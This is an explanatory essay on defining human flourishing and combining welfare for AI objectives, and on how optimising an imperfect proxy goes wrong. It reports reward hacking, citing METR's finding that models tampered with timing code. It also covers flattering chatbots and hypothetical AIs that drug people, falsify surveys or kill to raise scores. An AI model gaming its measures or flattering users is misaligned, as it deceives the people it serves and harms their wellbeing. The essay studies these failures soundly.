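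Laukkonen and colleagues reply that guidance is acceptable when people authorise it. A client hires a lawyer for her expertise but still makes the final decision. Similarly, one user could choose an assistant that just follows instructions, while another could choose one that holds her to her long-term goals. This works well for a woman who asks her assistant to remind her to exercise. It is less clear what the assistant should do if she asks it on Monday to block gambling sites and on Friday orders it to unblock them. An AI may also have influenced the wishes it later appeals to. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist what someone says she wants. Gabriel and colleagues call the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in designing assistants.

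Nussbaum's reply is easier to build into a formal standard. She argues that governments should secure capabilities, or real opportunities, and let adults decide whether to use them. Her standard requires that a man who is fasting have food available, but not that he eat it, which removes much of the pressure on individuals. Someone still has to choose which capabilities to include, and opportunities offer less protection to a small child or a person with severe dementia.

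### Scoring language models on flourishing

Developers can already test language models against a list like this. Hilliard and colleagues, most of them from the technology company Gloo and the firm Valkyrie Intelligence, built the Flourishing AI Benchmark from VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality. More than three-quarters of its 1,229 questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, for example on what to do after damaging a neighbour's property.

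Other language models judge the advice, each in the role of an expert in one domain. They answer 25 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a person could act on it, and harmful advice scores zero. Judges from other domains also score any advice they find relevant to theirs. A model's score in each domain is the geometric mean of its results on factual questions, on advice in that domain, and on relevant advice from other domains. Its overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores.

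Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models and set a target of 90 out of 100, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. The average score was 81 for finance but 35 for faith, where o3 scored 43. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

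The researchers chose the geometric mean so that strength in one domain couldn't hide weakness in another, but it makes little difference to the leading model, o3. An ordinary average of o3's seven scores is about 73, less than two points above its official result. Leaving out faith would raise its geometric mean from 72 to 78. Including faith therefore affected the result far more than the choice of average did, and VanderWeele himself regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components. The protection against harmful advice is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers first take an ordinary average over all the advice in a domain. With about 70 such questions on character, one harmful answer lowers a model's score there by little more than a point.

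Some of the scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini scored 85 percent for its advice on character but only 6 percent on the factual questions in that domain, where random guessing among four options would score about 25. Those questions are about whether actions are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020, and the low score may reflect how the model handles the format more than its grasp of good character. Hilliard and colleagues ran each model only once, and one of the judges was GPT-4o mini. They acknowledge a bias towards English-speaking cultures and have yet to compare the judges with human experts. The test also covers only single answers, while people often seek advice in long conversations. Most importantly, nobody tested whether following the advice improved anyone's life. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking users over time to find out whether an assistant helps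 them develop their own abilities or makes them dependent on it.

### Eight requirements

The cases in this section support eight requirements for a quality-of-life standard. They don't determine the exact contents of the list.

1. It has to count how life feels. Nearly nine in ten of De Brigard's students would rather keep a pleasant illusion than wake up in prison, so contact with reality can't be all that matters.
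2. It has to count some facts that a person never experiences. Otherwise the deceived husband's life scores the same as that of a man whose wife loves him.
3. It has to distinguish what people can do from what they actually do, as the man who fasts and the man who starves show.
4. It needs a measure of agency that doesn't rely on feeling in control. A person whose wants an AI has gradually simplified may feel freer than ever.
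5. It should set minimum levels for the most important components, with some limit on what an AI may sacrifice to reach them. Without minimums, Nora's health and family make up for having no say in her own life. Without a limit, the last tenth of a point for one person can take priority over everyone else.
6. It must be able to leave two lives unranked. If two careers are on a par, a formula that always picks a winner is inventing a fact about them.
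7. It should let people set some of the weights for themselves, within the minimum levels. The user who wants a coach and the user who wants an obedient tool can both be reasonable.
8. It has to leave room for revision. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. An AI that had adopted the psychiatric standards of 1970 as a permanent definition of mental health would still be trying to cure gay people. The standard therefore needs a rule for who may change it and on what grounds, and the AI must not be able to use that rule to give itself an easier target.

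## How would many lives be combined into one standard?

Most decisions help some people and leave others worse off, so an AI needs the last rule in the chain, *W*, which combines the values of separate lives into one value for the world. Bentham's rule was to add them up. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why we should do this rather than, say, give extra weight to people who are badly off.

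### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a proof that overall value has to be a sum. He considered a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. His theorem has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
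2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall meets the same conditions.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the overall ranking:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

For example, suppose a coin toss will give either Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0, or Ben 10 and Ana 0. The alternative is a certain 5 for each. Both people have an expected utility of 5 either way, so by the third premise the two options are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. The equal outcome must therefore have that same average value, which means *W* can't include a bonus for equality.

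People who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the third premise, because after the toss one person has everything and the other nothing. Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If only one of two patients can have a medicine, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ana. But if it is equally good for either patient to get it, the second premise implies that the toss is no better than giving it to Ana.

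Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that Harsanyi had shown anything about well-being. His utilities come from rankings of gambles, and they may not be proportional to how well people's lives go. Suppose well-being is measured separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and that for both Ana and Ben a guaranteed 25 is as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. If 0 has a utility of 0 and 100 has a utility of 10, then 25 must have a utility of 5. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 if both of them are at 25, and also 10 if one is at 100 and the other at 0. But total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so adding up utilities doesn't always give total well-being.

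Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that terms like "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one, and that the dispute is mostly about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he doesn't accept the defence of Harsanyi that others built on it.

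Greaves's argument is convincing if nothing else determines the scale. But a standard built on valence may have a second scale, such as Edgeworth's area under the curve, and its designers would then have to decide which of the two to add up. The theorem also does not set the weights, as Greaves accepts, so designers would still have to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

Without a way to compare gains and losses between people, a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 would apply. He proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. The problem arises because the rule uses only each person's order of preference. Once it can also compare gains and losses between people,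 adding them up meets the other requirements.

### When the number of people changes

Harsanyi assumed that the same people exist whatever anyone decides, but housing, health and climate policies affect how many people are born. To compare populations of different sizes, we can let a score of 0 mean a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and assume that scores are comparable between people.

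On the total view, the best population is the one whose members' quality-of-life scores have the highest sum. Ten lives at 90 add up to 900 and a thousand lives at 1 add up to 1,000, so the thousand lives count as better. Derek Parfit gave the classic statement of this result in 1984 and called it the repugnant conclusion. On this view, for any large population of people with excellent lives, a much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

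On the average view, the ten lives at 90 are far better. But suppose we must add to them either one person at −10, whose life is worse than nothing, or ten people at 50, who have good lives. The average would be 80.9 with the first addition and 70 with the second, so the average view favours creating the miserable person. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion. In a world where everyone suffers terribly, the average view even favours adding people who suffer slightly less. For example, adding ten people at −80 to ten at −90 raises the average to −85.

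The average view doesn't reliably avoid the repugnant conclusion either. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers adding lives to a large population that no decision can affect, such as everyone who lived in the past. Suppose a million such lives average 0. Adding ten lives at 90 raises the overall average to 0.0009, and adding a thousand lives at 1 raises it to 0.0010, so the average view also favors the thousand lives.

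Several economists and philosophers have looked for a compromise, and Arrhenius shows where three of their formulas go wrong. Yew-Kwang Ng's formula multiplies the average by a factor that grows ever more slowly as the population rises. Suppose the population is one person at 100. With one setting of the formula, adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives 94, so adding the unhappy life ranks higher. Theodore Sider's formula counts the best-off person's score in full and gives each further person less weight. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, two people at 50 are worth 95, but one at 60 and one at 39 are worth 95.1, so a less equal outcome can rank higher even when its total is lower. For this reason, Sider doesn't endorse the formula.

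Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed critical level from the utility of each life before adding up the results. With a level of 5, a thousand lives at 1 count as −4,000, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But ten lives at −100 count as only −1,050, so creating ten people in agony would be better than creating a thousand whose lives are just worth living. This is called the sadistic conclusion. According to *Revisiting variable value population principles*, the three later proved that, under a mild technical condition, any rule that adds up utilities when the number of people is fixed leads to either the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) offers a way to avoid both while keeping the standard axioms of population economics.

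A rule that judges every population by its worst-off member avoids both conclusions, but it lets one life at −1 outweigh any number of excellent lives.

### Arrhenius's theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that every complete ranking of populations by well-being has at least one flaw of this kind. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, strengthened the result. This version also covers rankings with gaps, and it doesn't assume that the repugnant conclusion is false. No ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

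1. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and all of them are better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
2. Non-extreme priority: if enough people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones, this makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
3. Non-elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
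4. Weak non-sadism: there is some number of bad lives, at some level of misery, that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
5. Weak quality addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The following populations, with invented numbers, show how the conditions collide.

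| Population | Lives | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,020 at 2 | 20,040 | 2 |
| B | 20 at 90 and 10,000 at 1 | 11,800 | 1.2 |
| C | 20 at 90 and 5 at −50 | 1,550 | 62 |
| D | 10 at 90 and 15 at 3 | 945 | 37.8 |
| E | 10,020 at 3 | 30,060 | 3 |

A is at least as good as B by repeated application of non-elitism, because going from B to A lowers 20 people to level 2 and raises 10,000 people to that same level. B is at least as good as C by weak non-sadism, because both contain the same 20 excellent lives, but B adds people whose lives are worth living and C adds people in misery.

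C is at least as good as D by non-extreme priority, again applied in many small steps. C has ten more people with excellent lives than D, which makes up for five people being at −50 instead of 3. D and E both contain 15 lives at 3, to which D adds ten excellent lives and E adds 10,005 more lives at 3. D is at least as good as E because weak quality addition and non-extreme priority together imply that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones.

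Together, these steps imply that A is at least as good as E. But A and E are the same size and everyone in E is better off, so E is better than A by egalitarian dominance. This contradiction doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If ten excellent lives seem too few to make up for five miserable ones, we can use a thousand and enlarge the other groups to match.

Each rule contradicts at least one step in the chain. On the total view, E is far better than D. C is better than B on the average view and also with a critical level of 5. If only the worst-off person counts, D is better than C.

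### Which condition could be false?

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, would keep all five judgements and deny that "better than" is transitive. An AI with a utility function can't do this, because it ranks outcomes by number and "greater than" is transitive. Arrhenius argues that denying transitivity wouldn't help anyone else much either, since he can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose. The theorems then lead to a situation in which every available choice is wrong, rather than to a contradiction.

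Others question the assumption that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life down to one barely worth living. If there is a sharp break along the way, a ranking can give excellent lives absolute priority and still meet the conditions. But an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability would then prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of one more excellent life to guaranteeing modestly good lives for any number of people.

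Many specialists think the repugnant conclusion itself may be acceptable. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers signed a statement that a theory of population can be adequate without avoiding it (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*). They took no position on whether the conclusion is true, and their reasons for signing differed. Some argued that people can't intuitively grasp very large numbers, may picture themselves among the happy few, and may imagine a life "barely worth living" as worse than it is, when by definition it contains more good than bad. Others pointed out that such enormous populations may never be possible, so theories that disagree about the conclusion could still agree in every real decision.

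The statement makes it more reasonable to give up condition 5, but doing so means accepting more than the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a world of excellent lives is worse than a world that contains people in torment and enough other people whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness could accept Parfit's conclusion and still reject this one. The point about practice also depends on who decides. A health ministry will never choose between ten billion people and a trillion, but the designers of a standard for the whole future can't assume that an AI will never face that choice.

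### Eckersley's argument

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concludes from such theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an exact utility function. He means current systems as well as future superintelligence, since a system that divides doctors' time and laboratory tests among patients already trades the length of some lives against the quality of others. In his view, learning the function from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a learned function that ranks every outcome must also violate one of the conditions. People disagree about which condition to give up, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine.

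Eckersley suggests that designers make the objective uncertain. One way is a partial ranking, in which the AI leaves some pairs of populations unranked, as designers might do with two good lives that are on a par. He proves that at least two pairs must be left unranked. Suppose an AI accepts every comparison in the table except the one between D and E. It then ranks E above A, A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as D. Together these rankings make E better than D, so the pair isn't unranked after all.

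The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that D is at least as good as E. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the five comparisons, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one of them is 20 percent or more. In general, at least one comparison in a cycle of *n* has a probability of violation of 1/*n* or higher.

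Both versions leave the AI without clear instructions in some cases. Eckersley suggests that it could then ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing. Asking people is the most sensible choice when there is time. Doing nothing also affects who will live. If the AI assigns numerical values under each possible ranking and averages them by probability, it is using a single utility function again, which by the theorem must have some flaw. It could instead compare options in pairs and prefer the one more likely to be better, but these preferences can form a cycle. If the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY are equally likely, X probably beats Y, Y probably beats Z, and Z probably beats X.

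The theorems apply to every consistent ranking of populations, whoever makes it. A parliament or a philosopher with a consistent view violates one of the conditions, as a machine does, and partial rankings don't satisfy all five either. Eckersley counts an unranked pair as a milder failure than a wrong ranking, which is plausible if someone can resolve the case later. The theorems are therefore not a special objection to formal definitions. They do show that no formula fits all our convictions, and that any formula designers choose will seem clearly wrong to some thoughtful people. Human institutions face the same conflict, but they can give up different conditions at different times, and this inconsistency prevents any single error from being applied everywhere.

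### Who counts?

Every formula so far starts from a list of lives, and none determines which lives should be included. Harsanyi's theorem works for any finite group, whether the citizens of one town or every creature that can feel.

If only people alive today count, an AI has no reason to prevent a leak of nuclear waste in 200 years. Eckersley warns that systems which learn from living people's preferences may drift towards this view, because future people can't state theirs. Some philosophers take a middle position and count future people, but consider an outcome worse only if it is worse for a particular person. This works badly for long-term decisions. If a country adopts a policy that uses up its resources, people born there in two centuries might have a quality of life of 40 instead of 70. But the policy will also have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those people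 would not otherwise have existed, and the policy has made none of them worse off.

On the total and average views, this loss counts in full, because only the scores matter and not whose they are. The drawback is that replacing ten people at 60 with ten others at 90 is then as great an improvement as raising the first ten to 90. An AI could also alter people instead of replacing them. Suppose it changes a lonely man's temperament so that he no longer wants company, and his score rises from 50 to 80. The total is the same as if finding friends had raised his score to 80. A designer who thinks the two cases differ has to specify in the standard which changes to a person are allowed and whether he must agree to them first. Consent can't settle every case, because no child agrees to the temperament she is born with.

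Including animals can reverse a decision. A farming method might raise the scores of 1,000 people by 2 points each and lower those of 10,000 hens by 1 point each. If only humans count, the total rises by 2,000 points. If a hen's point counts as much as a person's, the total falls by 8,000. The gains and losses are equal when a hen's point counts a fifth as much as a person's. A standard that covers animals also has its own version of the repugnant conclusion, in which the huge population could consist of sheep, as Arrhenius notes.

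Conscious machines, if they are possible, would make the number of lives harder to control, because software is easy to copy. Eight billion people who each score 60 have a total of 480 billion. A trillion conscious programs that each score 1 would have about twice that total, so on the total view an AI might have good reason to give them the electricity that people need. But if the standard left the programs out, the AI could run a trillion suffering ones without lowering its score.

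A standard limited to humans gives all these other beings a weight of zero, which is itself a moral judgement. Designers could soften this with a separate rule against cruelty, but the AI would still need to know which animals and machines can suffer, and no theory of valence can yet identify them. The term "human" is also inexact. If someone's brain were copied into a computer and the copy had her memories and character, a definition based on biology would exclude the copy, while one based on memory and character would include it and every further copy.

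## What happens when a powerful AI maximises an imperfect standard?

A standard gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out, whether that is a hen, a copied brain or a person's friendships. The omission may never matter if the AI can do very little. But friendships take up free time, and a powerful AI that maximises the standard will score higher if people spend that time on something the standard includes.

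### An objective with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when such a gap is costly. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, but the objective she gives a machine names only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They make five assumptions:

1. The person's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises, without sudden jumps.
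2. Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
3. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
4. The machine's objective, the proxy, rises with every attribute it names and ignores the rest.
5. The machine improves the proxy step by step until it is as high as possible.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

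This isn't always a disaster, since people can live without some things. The main theorem gives the condition for disaster, which is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than whatever level of utility you choose, however low. (Mathematically, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set, which is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity.) If and only if this condition holds, every incomplete proxy will lead the machine below the chosen level when an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, guarantee that the condition holds.

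For example, suppose a woman has 12 units of resources to divide among her health (*a*), comfort (*b*) and friendships (*c*). The true value of her life is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling any one of them adds the same amount. An AI whose objective is only ln *a* + ln *b* starts when she has plenty of friendship and little else.

| Health | Comfort | Friendships | AI's score | True value |
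|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the AI improves her life until it reaches the best possible split, 4, 4, 4. Anyone who checked at that point would conclude that the objective worked. After that, its score keeps rising while her life gets worse. As the split approaches 6, 6, 0, the true value falls without limit.

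The size of the loss depends on how bad it is to have no friends at all. If the true value were the sum of the square roots, the best split would be worth 6 and the AI's choice about 4.9, a loss of 18 percent. If the true value were *a* + *b* + *c*, the omission would cause no loss, because any split of the 12 units would be equally good. Designers who don't know which formula is right can't tell how large the loss from an omission will be.

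Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and variety are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. Total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The best possible total under their formula is 20, and a system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends up with about 14.

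### Holding things fixed and checking often

The AI's designers could require it to give the woman at least one unit of friendship. It would then choose 5.5 units of each of the other two goods and 1 of friendship, for a true value of 3.41. But to set this minimum, the designers must already know that friendship matters, in which case they could have put it in the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy that needs less knowledge, in which the machine must leave every unnamed attribute at its present level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. If the woman starts at 1, 3, 8, the AI can move her to 2, 2, 8 and raise the true value from 3.18 to 3.47. It can't reach 4.16, because friendship must stay at 8. The remedy is difficult in practice because the machine must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried penalising any large change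 to the world, but an AI penalised this way may also leave existing harms in place.

In the other remedy, a person checks the results at regular intervals and either changes the objective or switches the machine off. If the machine were allowed to waste resources, it could destroy much friendship for a tiny gain in comfort, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that it takes from an unnamed attribute only what it needs to improve a named one. The person can then name the attributes that currently bring the most extra utility per unit of resource. When health and comfort are at 2 and friendship is at 8, she should name health and comfort. She should stop the machine when all three are at 4, because each then brings the same extra utility per unit.

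Combining the remedies works better still in theory. In each round, the person names the attributes that bring the most and the least extra utility, and the machine leaves the others alone. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. But all the guarantees for regular checks require the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and to let them change its objective. Loneliness may take years to show, so an AI that reorganised a city in a month would be moving much too fast.

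### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. People usually summarise this observation, known as Goodhart's law, as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". One reason is that the measure can leave out something valuable. A care home's AI whose standard covers health and safety but not friendship might keep residents in their rooms to reduce infections.

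A good can also be in the standard but badly measured. If the AI measures friendship by the number of visits, it can fill each day with two-minute visits from strangers. Or it may measure friendship correctly but give it the wrong weight. In the example above, an objective that gives friendship 1 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two goods leads to an allocation of 5.94, 5.94 and 0.12, with a true value of only 1.44.

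In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research prove that if nobody can increase one attribute of a state without reducing another, some proxy that rewards all the right attributes ranks that state highest. Wrong weights can therefore make a proxy favour the wrong state. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, it may give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many cheap meals as possible.

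They also show that a proxy can agree with people's values almost everywhere and still fail. Suppose an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. If the AI uses the same scores but gives the collision 1.0, it will choose the collision. In a continuous world, a disastrous proxy can pass tests on sampled situations, however rarely those tests allow it to disagree with people's values. But these proofs establish only that such proxies are possible. The constructions are rather unnatural, and nobody knows how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

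Random errors become more misleading as the AI considers more options. Suppose every plan for a city has a true score of 50, but the AI's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the plan that looks best out of ten will appear to score about 58, the best out of a thousand 66, and the best out of a million 74. The AI's choice is no worse for this error because the plans are equally good, but the same effect favours strange plans whose scores are hardest to estimate.

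Tampering is different because the AI changes the measurement itself. The care home's AI could drug residents so that they tick "completely satisfied", or alter their answers afterwards. Adding the missing goods or improving the questionnaire won't help if the AI controls the replies. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that some leading models, when asked to make a program run faster, interfered with the code that timed it. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no.

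### Chatbots that flatter

The gap between a score and its purpose also appears in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

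Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested how weeks of chatbot flattery affect people. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same 2024 version of GPT-4o. Over three weeks, each user had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

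People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards than those who talked to the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the experiment (an average of 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their general mood was no better.

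In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The effects on people's relationships were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They recorded it in weekly surveys, which the group without a chatbot didn't complete, so the affirming chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it. They also told the affirming model to agree with people rather than training it to maximise ratings. Still, their results show that a developer who compared the chatbots by users'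 ratings after each conversation would choose the affirming one, and those ratings would not reveal any harm to friendships. Letting users choose would not solve this, because most of them would also choose the affirming chatbot.

### "Make people happy"

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its stated goal in a way nobody intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, added that it might forcibly lobotomise people, or kill everyone, since "all people are happy" is technically true if there are no people.

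In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) think part of the problem is that happiness is too narrow a goal. They suggest PERMA, a concept from psychology that divides well-being into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person with a paralysed face, electrodes in her brain or a lobotomy is unlikely to do well on all five.

This works only if the AI has to check facts about a person's life. Psychologists usually measure the five elements with questionnaires, and someone with the right electrodes might report loving relationships and a deep sense of meaning. An AI that maximised her answers would have five feelings to produce instead of one. If "relationships" requires other people to care about her, the electrodes aren't enough, but the AI then has to measure whether those people care, which is much harder than measuring her answers.

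A richer definition of a good life also doesn't stop an AI from killing people. Aliman and Kester point out that an empty world technically satisfies "make all people flourish". An AI might also secretly kill people until only a few remain, all of them flourishing and unaware of the killings. These failures come from the rule for combining lives. If 10 people have a score of 90 and 90 people have 40, the average is 45. Killing the 90 raises the average to 90 but cuts the total from 4,500 to 900. Maximising the total would rule out this plan, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

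Their own solution is to let the standard depend on how people today react to a whole course of events, including how it comes about. The secret killings would horrify nearly everyone, so the plan would score badly even if the survivors were happy. They suggest using virtual reality to help people imagine possible futures more accurately. This is better than judging only the final population, but, as they acknowledge, nobody can collect reactions to every possible future. The AI would have to predict most of them, and an error in those predictions could cause the same trouble as an error in any other proxy. The AI could also try to change what horrifies people.

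The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks such mistakes are not a general feature of machine intelligence, and Aliman and Kester agree. A modern language model can easily explain that someone who asks for happiness doesn't want electrodes. This is a good reply to stories about machines that misunderstand plain English, but an AI whose aim is a fixed formula can understand what its designers meant and still maximise the formula.

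### How fragile is value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving a single human value out of an AI could make the whole future worthless, though only some omissions would do this. If an AI had every human value except our dislike of repetition, it might replay a single ideal experience forever. If it valued the right feelings but not what they are about, it would produce the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without any real discoveries or friends. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it might fill the universe with achievements that nobody was there to enjoy.

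Each example removes an entire component of value, which the researcher Katja Grace has pointed out is a rather special kind of small mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a stronger claim. Yudkowsky imagines an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and expects its value to fall rapidly if someone begins to change it.

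Carlsmith's best candidate for an argument supporting this broader claim is "extremal Goodhart". Two measures may agree closely on ordinary options but diverge on the strange ones a powerful AI finds when it searches a much larger space. In that case, a top score on the wrong measure would not help predict the score on the right one. The expected result would then be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

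Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. In the earlier example with 12 units, suppose the AI gives health, comfort and friendship weights of 30, 30 and 40 percent instead of equal thirds. It chooses 3.6, 3.6 and 4.8, which only lowers the true value from 4.16 to 4.13, even though the AI is maximising without restraint. Leaving friendship out, however, is disastrous, and so is a spike in the score like the one at the railway junction. Value can therefore be fragile to some errors but not others.

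The argument also depends on what people care about. If someone thinks only suffering matters, a universe of lifeless paperclips is acceptable to them. A person who needs only a modest share of the world's resources might still live fairly well under an AI with somewhat different aims, as long as it left her that share.

Carlsmith tests the argument by applying it to human beings. No two people have the same values, and some of his friends would accept endless repetition or an experience machine. If every small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, each person's ideal future would be worthless to everyone else. He suspects that many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, which is some evidence against the broadest version of Yudkowsky's claim. However, people have never had the power to optimise the whole future. The writer Scott Alexander compares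 moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region, because the theories agree on familiar cases and diverge on extreme ones.

How bad a flawed future seems also depends on what it is compared with. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a single flaw, even one that is easy to overlook, could remove most of the value humanity might have achieved. They think this could happen even in a world of abundance where everyone gets most of what they want for themselves. Such a future might still be wonderful compared with life today. If they are right, a 60–40 gamble between the best kind of future and extinction could be better than a guaranteed future of this sort, a conclusion many people would find hard to accept.

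A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses the analogy of building an aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. Engineers also find out quickly when a design doesn't fly, and a mistake in one aircraft doesn't affect all the others. Designers of a standard for the whole future may be unable to find their mistakes quickly or limit the effects.

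### Doing less than the maximum

Designers can reduce these dangers by asking the AI to reach a set level instead of the highest possible score. Suppose the woman's AI has to provide only three units each of health and comfort. That takes six of the 12 units. If the other six go to her friendships, the true value is 3.99, close to the best possible 4.16, even if the AI has no information about friendship.

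But the AI also has no reason to leave those six units alone, because the split 6, 6, 0 reaches both levels too. If it maximises its chance of reaching the levels, it may keep collecting resources to raise that chance from 99 percent to 99.9. Designers can tell it to stop at 99 percent, but they still need another way to decide which acceptable plan it carries out. The target must also be set on the right measure, since a drugged patient who reports a satisfaction of 8 still meets a target of 7.

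Another option is to limit how hard the AI searches. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer", which the Dovetail researchers mention as a possible alternative to unlimited optimisation. It scores the actions that people might ordinarily take and picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it would be if people were choosing. If people would choose a disastrous plan once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would choose one at most once in 10,000.

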